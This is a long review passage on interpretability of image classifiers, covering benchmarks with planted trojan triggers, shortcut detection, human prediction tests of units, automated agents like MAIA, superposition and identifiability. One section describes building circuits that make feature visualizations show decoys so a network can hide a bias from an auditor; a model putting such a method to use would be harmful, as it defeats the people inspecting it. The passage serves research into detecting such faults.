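A 2024 conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning held a competition based on the benchmark. Under the rules in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, each team submitted ten images or captions per trigger, and the organisers asked 100 contractors to identify the triggers from them. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the entry from Jieun Yun's team beat the previous record of 49%, although the styles were still very hard to identify.

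A second challenge was closer to real debugging because it had no multiple-choice options. The network contained four more natural-object triggers that the organisers had kept secret, and participants submitted five entries trying to name them.

| Planted answer | Secret trigger | How often the trigger worked | Entries that named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | 24% | 5 of 5 |
| Drum | Carrot | 32% | 3 of 5 |
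| Coho salmon | Chair | 18% | 4 of 5 |
| Punching bag | Potted plant | 40% | 3 of 5 |

Overall, 15 of the 20 guesses were right, and two entries named all four triggers. One was from Yun's team. The other used the method in *TextCAVs* (2024), which turns the name of any concept into a direction v in the network's activations a. The network's sensitivity to the concept, for a class with score y, is

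sensitivity = v · ∂y/∂a

A network's "lawn mower" score is probably sensitive to "grass" even if no one has planted a trigger, so the automated version of TextCAVs subtracts the sensitivity of an ordinary ImageNet network and ranks concepts by the difference. Yun's team also compared the network with a clean one. Someone looking for a natural cue has no clean network to compare against, because any network trained on the same photographs will probably have learned the same cue.

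One of the wrong guesses for the punching bag was "boxing gloves", which may correctly describe a cue that the network learned from ordinary photographs. The answer key contains only the planted cue, so a correct description of any other cue the network uses counts as a mistake.

### A secret rule for handwritten digits

These tests only require identifying which cue triggers an answer. Stephen Casper, who ran the benchmark, also set a challenge that required explaining the mechanism. He invented a rule that divides images of handwritten digits into two classes, trained a small convolutional network on the resulting labels, and invited others to work out the rule from the network and the images, without the labels. As hints, he told them that the rule fits in one sentence and that the network was 95.58% accurate on test images, and he gave them a picture of a handwritten 1.

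The solvers describe their work in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges EIS VII*. They concentrated on a layer of 200 neurons just before the output:

1. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to plot the layer's activations in two dimensions. The points formed a V. Images that the network put in class 0 were at the corner, and those in class 1 were along the two arms.
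2. They made feature visualizations of all 200 neurons. Many showed either a 1 or its photographic negative, and these neurons accounted for most of the two arms.
3. They added the hint picture to the plot, and it was the furthest point along one arm. The furthest image on the other arm was a 0, which led nowhere. They then tried the negative of the hint picture, and it matched the second arm.
4. They tried several formulas for similarity until one separated the classes cleanly.

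Their formula compares an image x with the hint picture c:

s(x) = Σ_p x_p · (c_p − 0.5)

Here x_p is the brightness of pixel p, from 0 to 255, and c_p is the brightness of the same pixel in the hint picture, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The image belongs to class 0 if s is between −17,305 and −7,762, and to class 1 otherwise.

The digits are white on black, so bright pixels on the stroke of the 1 add to s and all other bright pixels subtract from it. If the hint picture is pure black and white, each pixel adds or subtracts half its brightness. A digit with 5,000 of its total brightness of 20,000 on the stroke scores 2,500 − 7,500 = −5,000. It resembles a 1 and belongs to class 1. A digit with 3,000 on the stroke and 22,000 elsewhere scores −9,500 and belongs to class 0. A large, thick 0 with 2,000 on the stroke and 40,000 elsewhere scores −19,000 and belongs to class 1 again, because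 it resembles the negative.

The formula matched the network's label for 96.2% of images, whereas always answering "class 1" would have matched about half. Casper confirmed that the rule was right.

The solvers also tested their proposed mechanism, in which 48 neurons detect the 1, 31 detect its negative and 121 do nothing. They disabled neurons by setting each one to its lowest value across the images. Setting neurons to zero had given misleading results because zero was not the normal resting value of the 31 negative-detectors. With those 31 disabled, the network's labels for images resembling the negative were no better than chance, while its labels for images resembling a 1 hardly changed. Disabling the 48 neurons that detect the 1 reversed this pattern.

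The most demanding test was causal scrubbing, which replaces many activations at once with values from other images. The replacements come only from images that the proposed explanation treats as equivalent, so the network's labels should not change if the explanation is right. Between 93% and 94% of the labels stayed the same, which leaves 6% to 7% unexplained.

The solvers attribute the formula's disagreements with the network to the network's own errors. This is plausible, because the network's outputs match the secret rule about as often as they match the formula. But a full account of the network would also explain its errors. The solvers also don't trace how the convolutional layers build the two kinds of detector from pixels. And the picture they were given as a hint was the template used in the secret rule, which is help that nobody has when studying a natural feature.

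A second post by the same solvers, also titled *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges EIS VII*, describes a companion challenge in which a small transformer labelled pairs of numbers. They worked out how the network chose its labels but could not recover the secret rule, and they argue that the network had never learned it. An answer key taken from the training labels can therefore be wrong about what the network learned.

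### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the competition, the teams knew that someone had planted triggers and which wrong answers they produced, but a hospital that buys a classifier knows neither. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

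To check whether a network relied on the cue, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often its answer changed to the planted class. They counted the network as relying on the cue if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10%.

When the test image contained the tag, saliency maps for the shortcut networks usually highlighted it. On the dog photographs, the similarity between these maps and a perfect map of the tag was 0.71–0.88, where 1 means identical. But maps for normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.73–0.81. The maps therefore provided little evidence about whether a network used the tag, just as Clark and colleagues found with watermarks. All the methods performed poorly on the blur.

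A user who doesn't suspect the tag may also never look at an image that contains one, and a saliency map can highlight only what is in the image. TCAV, which rates how much a named concept matters to a class, has a similar limitation. It revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but its ratings of ordinary medical concepts did not distinguish the shortcut networks from the normal ones.

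The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier. The table gives the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a shortcut.

| Explanation shown | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
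| Concept ratings (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

People who saw an explanation were somewhat less favourable towards the classifier than those who saw none. But only people who had both a warning and the TCAV ratings tended to reject it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts after all. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of networks with and without the shortcut. If the two sets differ, the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but a user with only one network still has to recognise that something is wrong.

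An automated search may help by testing many more suspected cues than a person would. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) ran such a search with an agent based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent proposes a cue, generates and edits images to test it, and reaches a conclusion. It then generates ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. If the scores don't fit, it revises the conclusion and tries again.

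Li and colleagues built 130 artificial recognition systems to test the agent. Each combines an object detector with a second model that checks for a planted condition, such as a beach behind a bird, and lowers the score if the condition is missing. The agent's conclusions predicted the scores better over successive rounds, and better than those of earlier methods did. They predicted the scores less well when the planted condition had a weaker effect, but in that case even a perfect description does so less well.

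Ten further systems had two planted conditions. The agent found both in four of the five systems that required both at once, but in only one of the five where either was enough. Li and colleagues suggest that it stops searching once it finds one sufficient cue. Natural classifiers often resemble the second group. For example, Chockler and colleagues studied a starfish photograph in which each of four separate regions was sufficient for the classifier's answer.

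The agent also examined CLIP and concluded that it recognises teachers partly by their classrooms and scientists by traditional laboratories. New images supported these conclusions, but there was no answer key to show which other cues the agent had missed. The agent was based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, so one based on a newer model may find more cues.

### Images whose correct explanation can be calculated

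A planted trigger provides a single right answer for the whole network. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, wanted a right answer for every pixel. They generated 500,000 small images of circular and square frames and trained a convolutional network to decide which shape covered more pixels. It was right over 99% of the time. For the answer "squares", the evidence is

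number of square pixels − number of circle pixels

so, compared with a blank image, each square pixel should count as +1, each circle pixel as −1 and the background as 0.

The researchers compared the methods on an image in which the square had 270 pixels and the circle had 180, and on another in which the circle was larger. The best method was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the units that contributed. Its maps correlated with the correct answer at 0.8–0.9. Several popular methods, including integrated gradients, reached 0.5–0.6. Another version of relevance propagation reached only 0.1–0.2 because it counted both shapes as evidence for the answer. Its maps were smooth and highlighted all the frames, so a scientist who didn't know the correct answer might well have preferred them.

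In a second test, the researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the frames became 0 and the background −1. They adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate:

b_j* = b_j + Σ_i w_ij

This left all the network's answers unchanged but completely changed several of the explanations. Methods that multiply each pixel by the gradient of the score, x_i · ∂y/∂x_i, always give zero where x_i is zero, so they now marked the inside of every frame as irrelevant. A change of units, such as from kelvin to degrees Celsius, could have the same effect in a study of real climate data.

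The gradient alone avoids this problem, but it measures how sensitive the output is to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributes to the output. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) draws this distinction. If y = 3x, the sensitivity of y to x is always 3, but when x is 0, its contribution is also 0.

Mamalakis and colleagues then trained a network to count atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, in simulated weather maps. The methods again disagreed, and for this task nobody could calculate which explanation was right. Several methods produced mostly noise, probably because this network was deeper.

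The study did not include Grad-CAM, the method used to make the maps of the rock photographs. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* describes a suitable test for Grad-CAM and related methods, in which geometric shapes are placed on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Some of the shapes are tiny, which makes the test hard for methods that produce coarse maps.

All these calculations assume that the network solves the task in the intended way. Mamalakis and colleagues used a large number of training images to make this likely, but a network could still judge area from the length of the outlines and be right nearly every time. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that answers derived from synthetic data can be trusted only if researchers also build the network by hand, since many different networks can fit the same data. Li and colleagues' artificial systems meet this condition,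 but they are less like ordinary trained classifiers.

### From planted cues to natural ones

Planted and natural cues are arguably the same kind of thing. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, and the trained network then tended to label other animals and objects as cats when they had hats. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network label it "tennis ball", although nobody planted that trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no method can distinguish planted triggers from natural features without assumptions about one or the other.

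The assumption they propose is that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define the strength of a feature as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the network's average performance on images with the feature after training on k other images that have it. One more photograph of a rare dog breed improves performance on that breed a lot, while one more photograph with grass in it makes little difference. By this measure, planted triggers are like the rare breed. Casper and colleagues warn for the same reason that finding trojans may be much easier than finding real faults.

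The evidence is mixed on whether rarer or weaker cues are harder to find. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted a patch in varying shares of the training images for one class, and their method located the patch better when it was more common. But *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports success with shortcuts that appear in only a small fraction of images. In the 2024 competition, more teams found the chair trigger, which worked 18% of the time, than the potted plant trigger, which worked 40% of the time, though four triggers are too few to establish a pattern.

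Cues that affect the whole image seem to be a more consistent problem. People could not identify the planted styles, and explanations rarely revealed the planted blur. Some natural cues probably also affect the whole image, including whatever lets networks detect race in X-rays filtered too heavily for a radiologist to recognise. Newer benchmarks include such cues. For example, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes pictures of clothing with three alternative shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, and a tint over the whole image.

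Planted cues are also easier to name. Casper and colleagues chose objects that most people would recognise, so a team that suspected a spoon could write "spoon". But researchers studying fly synapses had to describe slight differences in brightness and size. A more realistic test would plant a cue with no everyday name, such as a slight change in the spacing of a texture, alongside a second cue that is also sufficient for the network's answer. Researchers could then measure how often people describe both cues accurately enough for someone else to add them to new images and change the answer.

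## Counts of understood features and tests of human prediction

Researchers know the correct explanation for cues they planted, but any network contains only a handful of these. To measure how much of a network people understand, they have to examine the features it learned by itself. Some have counted the features they could explain to their own satisfaction. Others have tested whether people can predict what a unit will do, which is a harder test to pass with a vague or mistaken explanation.

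### Three thousand neurons out of ten thousand

The best-known count comes from the Circuits researchers' work on InceptionV1. In the 2020 slides, Olah reports that they understood about 3,000 of its roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". Coverage was about 80% in early vision and 30% across the whole network, so it must have been below 30% in the later layers.

Olah divides reverse engineering a network into two steps, understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them. The count of 3,000 belongs to the first step. Olah does not define "quite well", but mentions a battery of techniques, and the slides include optimised images, photographs that activate a neuron, and tests of how a neuron responds as a curve rotates. These all show what a neuron detects, so a neuron could be among the 3,000 without being completely explained. It could be included even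 if nobody had traced its weights, removed it to see what changed, or asked why its trigger is associated with any class. Olah also said that nobody understood any non-trivial network, and asked how one would even define full understanding of InceptionV1.

Neurons may also be the wrong things to count. Olah suggested that some features might go unnoticed because each is only ever a small part of many neurons. Gorton later found curve features of this kind in InceptionV1. If there are many more, the researchers understood a smaller share of the network's features than of its neurons. Nobody knows how many features the network has in total.

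### Annotating 6,600 features

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined features instead of neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of three vision transformers: a standard ImageNet classifier, CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions. They annotated 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in total, and cross-checked their interpretations.

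The 6,600 features are those the researchers examined, not those they understood. To measure how interpretable the features were, they took 640 visualizations per layer, some of features and some of single neurons, and did not tell raters which were which. Each visualization showed the images, patches and classes associated with the strongest activation. Raters said whether they could interpret it, answering "yes" (1), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0), and gave a brief explanation. Sixteen people from outside the field also took part.

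Both groups rated features higher than neurons in every layer. Ratings were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle ones, where some features seemed to represent vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects. The average ratings don't show what share of the features people understood, because an average of 0.7 could mean that raters answered "yes" for 70% of the features and "no" for the rest, or "yes" for 40% and "maybe" for 60%.

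A "yes" also means only that the rater thought of a description that fitted the pictures. One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners that line up with the transformer's grid of patches, but not to the same corners split between patches. Kim and colleagues noticed this, but a rater could reasonably have written "L-shaped corner", which would have led to wrong predictions for split corners.

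They tested the curve features more thoroughly by plotting each feature's activation against the angle of a curve, as the Circuits researchers had done. Each curve feature in the second layer responded to a specific angle, and together they covered the full range, so curve detectors are not unique to convolutional networks. Other features responded to a patch's position, such as its row or column. Kim and colleagues found these automatically from each feature's average activation at every position. Someone looking for a shared object in these features' top images might have found none and answered "no".

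Besides labelling features, the study links those in neighbouring layers into circuits. In the ImageNet classifier, these circuits preserved 94% of the class score on average, relative to a baseline with no circuit, while random circuits preserved 30%. Removing a circuit's features from one layer reduced the activity of its later features by about 54%, compared with 36% for random circuits. These results are evidence about how the network uses the features and, to some extent, how it computes them. But because the method averages each feature over all the patches and bypasses the attention mechanism, it can show that one feature affects another without showing how the network's weights produce the effect.

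### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

Someone who knows what activates a unit should be able to predict what will happen when part of the image is covered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with units from InceptionV1, as follows:

1. Choose a unit and a photograph that activates it strongly.
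2. Make two copies of the photograph and cover a square of 90 × 90 pixels in each. In one copy, put the square where it lowers the activation most, and in the other, where it lowers it least.
3. Show a participant nine reference images for the unit, such as feature visualizations.
4. Ask which of the two copies activates the unit more.

Each of five groups of 50 online workers received a different kind of reference image, or none. Two of the researchers also did the task under all five conditions. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

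| Reference images | Online workers, % correct | Researchers, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67 | 69 |
| Photographs that activate the unit strongly | 67 | 73 |
| A mixture of both | 67 | 68 |
| Photographs blurred except for the important patch | 66 | 70 |
| None | 60 | 62 |

(The paper's abstract gives 68% for feature visualizations.) All the aids helped a little, and none was clearly better than the others. Participants without any aid did better than chance, probably because covering the main object usually matters more than covering the background. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible would have scored 63%. Feature visualizations added 7 or 8 of the 40 percentage points between the unaided score of 60% and a perfect score.

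This is a disappointing result for feature visualization, whose main attraction over photographs was that it isolates causes.

The average combines very different units, though. Accuracy was close to chance or just above it for most units, but a few were easy, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black. This is compatible with Olah's count. If the visualizations gave no help on 70% of the units, participants would have needed only about 83% accuracy on the other 30% to average 67%.

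The test was also hard for reasons unrelated to understanding. A square of fixed size may cover only part of what matters, and some pairs of copies differed little in activation. Participants tended to do better when the difference was larger. They took only about four to nine seconds per question, whereas the Circuits researchers spent months on the curve family. The experiment therefore measures what people learn from a quick look at nine pictures, and longer study might have improved their predictions.

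### Larger networks and harder questions

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), from the same group, tested whether newer networks are easier to understand. It compared nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units.

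With photographs as references, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. They did no better on any of the newer networks than on InceptionV1. Feature visualizations helped participants less than photographs did in every network for which the researchers made them.

The 80% applies only to extreme cases, because the two new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, the researchers also ran a slightly harder version of the task with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with feature visualizations it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy to predict in the first version were not reliably easy in the second. Recognising the images that activate a unit most is evidently a poor guide to how it responds to others, which is why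 the hand-labelled sample of weak activations was important to the work on curve detectors.

Even the 80% may overstate how well people understand the units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still did better than guessing, choosing correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could use the weakly activating references to rule out an answer, for example by deducing that the unit does not detect corn. The ResNet-50 scored slightly higher than the transformer in the 2023 results (83% against 80%), but the transformer's score is further above its new baseline.

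In Colin and colleagues' own tests, participants see the usual visualizations of a feature, then either click where they think it is active in a new image or describe the feature in their own words. They therefore have no second option to rule out. The researchers tested autoencoder features from six vision transformers and analysed answers from 377 people. They chose the features that mattered most to the prediction for each of 559 images, so the sample is more relevant to the networks' predictions than a random one.

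The median score for clicking ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for an ordinary ImageNet transformer, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. People agreed less about how to describe DINOv2's features than any other model's, yet they were most confident about them. A researcher's sense of having understood a feature is therefore weak evidence that they have, including when it is used to support a count like Olah's.

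The researchers scored each click by comparing it with a heat map of where the feature was active, so the scores depend on the map, although a second heat-map method gave broadly the same ranking of models. A correct click also doesn't establish which property of that area activates the feature, so a score of 86 doesn't mean that people understood 86% of the features.

### Scoring units without people

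Human tests are expensive. In the 2023 paper, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that it would cost about $25,000 to test all of the roughly 7,000 units they counted in InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a network trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new photograph q and a set of references E. The method computes

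D(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

where E⁺ contains strongly activating images and E⁻ weakly activating ones. If q⁺ is the photograph that activates the unit more and q⁻ the one that activates it less, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α · [D(q⁺) − D(q⁻)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and α controls how confident the estimate is. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

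These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. They also correctly predicted new results. The researchers picked the units with the highest and lowest scores in two networks, and 236 new participants found the high-scoring units easier than a random sample and the low-scoring units harder.

The researchers then scored over 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.54). Estimates of understanding based on InceptionV1 are therefore probably too high for other networks.

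A high score means that the images that activate a unit most strongly look alike, which is much less than an explanation of the unit. A ResNet-50 scored above chance even before training, apparently because many of its random units responded to colour. Its average score jumped during the first of 100 passes through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learned simple features, such as colours, and later replaced them with more complex ones. If so, the easiest features to recognise may not be the ones that account for the network's accuracy.

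The 2024 paper also found no systematic difference between a layer's original units and sparse autoencoder features, although Kim and colleagues' raters clearly preferred the autoencoder features. The 2024 comparison was exploratory and measured visual similarity, whereas Kim and colleagues asked people for their opinions. Running the covered-patch test on both kinds of feature would be a better way to settle the disagreement.

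### Visualizations that show the wrong thing

Feature visualizations may fail to help people because they are hard to read, or because they give a false picture of the unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the second is possible by building a circuit that makes a unit's visualization show anything they like. In simplified form, the unit's activation is

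A = max(0, D − k · (1 − e)) + max(0, F − k · e)

F is the activation of the normal unit, D is the activation of a decoy, and k is a very large number. A small built-in classifier sets e to 0 for photographs and to 1 for the artificial images that arise during optimisation. On a photograph, the first term is zero and A equals F, so the network behaves normally. During feature visualisation, the second term is zero and A equals D, so the resulting image shows whatever activates the decoy.

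The built-in classifier was right 99.5% of the time. With such circuits in InceptionV1, the researchers could make a visualization show the *Mona Lisa* or swap the visualizations of different classes. Swapping visualizations throughout the last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical visualizations without changing the network's accuracy. A company could use the same method to hide a bias from an auditor.

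These were deliberate manipulations, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary InceptionV1. They made visualizations of the units in its last layer, each of which stands for a known class, and recorded which earlier units the visualizations activated. If a crocodile visualization shows how the network recognises crocodiles, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of crocodiles. The researchers scaled similarity so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same class was close to 0, so a crocodile visualization resembled crocodile photographs about as little as photographs of other classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

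This finding seriously weakens the case for using visualizations to explain class units. It has less bearing on curve detectors, because a visualization passes through only a few layers before reaching a curve detector, and the comparison did not include visualizations of early units.

Geirhos and colleagues also looked for silent units, which stay inactive on every image in the ImageNet training set. In three ResNets, 2–4% of the units were silent, while InceptionV1 had only 11 silent units. Visualizations of silent units looked like those of other units. A clear visualization is therefore not evidence that the network uses the unit on real images.

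There is also a mathematical reason for caution, because you can infer little about a function from its highest point. Take f(x) = x and g(x) = x¹⁰ for x between 0 and 1. Both are smallest at 0 and largest at 1, so images of their maxima would be identical, but at x = 0.8, f is 0.8 and g is about 0.11. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the most and least activating inputs does not guarantee that you can correctly tell even whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

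Defenders of feature visualization can reply that nobody should rely on it alone. It supplied only one of the seven arguments for curve detectors, and the drawings, labelled photographs and weights would support the same conclusion without it. Geirhos and colleagues themselves say that the method is not a dead end. The reply is convincing for curves but less convincing for the rest of the 3,000 neurons, few of which can have received months of study.

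### Better pictures

Newer methods produce images that are much easier to recognise. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a set of reference photographs, instead of making the chosen unit's activation as high as possible. The references come from the class for a class unit, and from the most activating patches for a unit inside the network. Matching the distribution discourages repeated patterns, because they would produce far more high activations than a real photograph does. For units inside the network, the method also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen unit.

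A separate model, CLIP, identified the correct class for 67% of the images VITAL produced for a ResNet-50's class units, compared with 13% for images from an earlier method, MACO, and 69% for real photographs. In a study of 58 people, participants also rated the VITAL images higher, and their descriptions of those images were closer to the correct class name.

An image built to match photographs of a candle should look like a candle, whether or not the network relies on the parts that people recognise. In an example from the supplement to *VITAL*, weighting the activations by relevance for the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, produced an image of only the cap and its colour, because the stem had hardly contributed to the score. An image of the whole mushroom would therefore be easier to recognise but less faithful to the network. People also had little confidence in their interpretations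 of units inside the network, the ones that most need explaining. None of the three tasks in the main study required participants to predict the effect of changing an image, so VITAL's better ratings do not show that it would beat the 67% from 2021.

### Automated agents

Careful study of thousands of features requires automation. In 2024, researchers introduced MAIA, an agent that uses a language model to run experiments on other networks. The survey *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes MAIA's two purposes as interpreting features and discovering failures. The agent that Li and colleagues used to search for planted conditions was developed from MAIA. It can use newer language models and write several pieces of code for each experiment, building on results from earlier ones.

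Researchers were still using MAIA in late 2026. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts. According to its instructions, the agent can retrieve the photographs that most activate a unit, generate images from a written prompt, edit existing images, and measure how strongly the unit responds to each image. After 25 rounds, the agent is prompted to reach a conclusion.

An agent can use these tools to run causal tests of detection, for example by adding stripes to a picture of a horse and comparing the activations. A person might need an hour to prepare a few good edits, so an agent could make this step much faster.

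The instructions encourage small experiments but require no particular test, and the agent may stop as soon as it is confident. Its final answer is a description and a short label, so two agents could both answer "zebra stripes", one after a dozen careful image edits and the other after looking at a few photographs of zebras. To tell these cases apart, a user would need the record of the experiments or a new set of edited images to test the description on.

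Even a well-tested description covers only detection. The tools in *AnyBottle*'s instructions return a unit's activations, but they don't give the agent access to the weights, let it remove the unit, or report the effect on a class score. Li and colleagues' agent can also measure a whole system's score, so it can test whether a cue affects the answer, but not which units are responsible. Nothing in the design of these agents rules out giving them access to the weights and the ability to remove units, which would let them attempt the computation and use links as well.

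## Theoretical limits on identifying one causal explanation

An automated agent with access to a network's weights could compute every activation, repeat any test, and run far more experiments than people have so far. But more experiments lead to a full causal account only if their results can distinguish the right explanation from its rivals. There are theoretical reasons to think they sometimes can't, and some of these reasons are much more serious than others.

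### One unit, several meanings

One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Feature visualizations of the unit show a cat's eyes and whiskers, shiny car fronts and furry legs, so Olah and colleagues reject the idea that it detects one subtle property common to all three.

Such units are especially hard to interpret when they connect to each other. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections. A weight of 0.8 might exist because wheels are evidence for cars, while the other 24 connections are side effects that weights elsewhere cancel out. The weight alone isn't enough to identify which of the 25 matters.

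Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how superposition can produce such units in a network small enough to analyse. The network squeezes a list of features x into a smaller number of units h, then tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. With three equally important and equally rare features and only two units, the best solution places the three directions 120 degrees apart, forming a triangle. One such arrangement follows, with names borrowed from InceptionV1 (units in this toy network can have negative activations).

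| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Car front | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Cat legs | −1 | 0 |

Unit 1 is equally active for cat faces and car fronts, so it looks polysemantic when studied on its own. The network can still distinguish the two. If the bias is zero, it recovers the cat-face feature as ReLU(0.5 × unit 1 + 0.87 × unit 2). This gives about 1 for a cat face and 0 for a car front or cat legs, because their weighted sum is about −0.5 and the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

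The arrangement works less well when features occur together. A cat's face and legs in the same picture give activations of −0.5 and 0.87, and the network rebuilds both features at half strength. If all three features are present, both units are at zero, as they are for an empty picture. Superposition therefore helps only when features are rarely active at the same time. In an experiment with five features and two units, Elhage and colleagues found that the network stored only the two most important features when all five were common. It stored four when each feature was absent 80% of the time, and all five when each was absent 90% of the time. *Emergent phases of superposition*, a later theory of the same toy network, also describes a regime in which stored features overlap while others are left out.

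Polysemantic units can arise without superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Suppose two units store only two features, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Unit 1 responds to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere and a rotation recovers each one exactly.

In both cases the remedy is to work with directions instead of units. If d is the direction of an earlier feature, e is the direction of a later one and W now stands for the weights between the two layers, the connection between the features is

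connection = e · (W d)

Each of the 25 connections then has its own number, although the formula ignores any ReLU in between. Finding the directions is the hard part. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to find them, and *PURE* (2024) splits a polysemantic unit of an image network into purer features according to the circuits that feed it.

Superposition makes a full account take more work, perhaps enormously more, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units, but I don't think it makes one impossible. When two combinations of features produce identical activations, as when all three features are present and when none are, the later layers can't distinguish them either, and an accurate account would include that fact.

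### Many circuits for one behaviour

More fundamentally, several explanations may pass the same tests. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely, and researchers now ask whether explanations of networks are identifiable in the same sense.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which two different circuits reproduce a network's output perfectly. An input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Keeping only A and setting B to zero gives the same output as the full network, and so does keeping only B and setting A to zero. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size.

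Intervening on single units helps identify a causal explanation. Each entry in the table is the output after the intervention. If a circuit that leaves out a unit is correct, changing that unit will have no effect.

| | No intervention | A set to 0 | A set to 1 | B set to 0 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | X | X | 1 | X | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | X | 0 | 1 | X | X |
| Circuit with B only | X | X | X | 0 | 1 |
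| Circuit with both | X | X | 1 | X | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units matches the network in every case. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit would have missed the correct explanation, which is that either pathway is enough.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured the problem in networks small enough for a computer to check the candidate explanations one by one. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

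One search started with circuits: the researchers ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 parts that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to describe each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, but the same unit can fit more than one gate. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both of its inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1.2 when both are. The unit is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0.3 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only those above 0.8. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent descriptions each, or about 45,500 in total.

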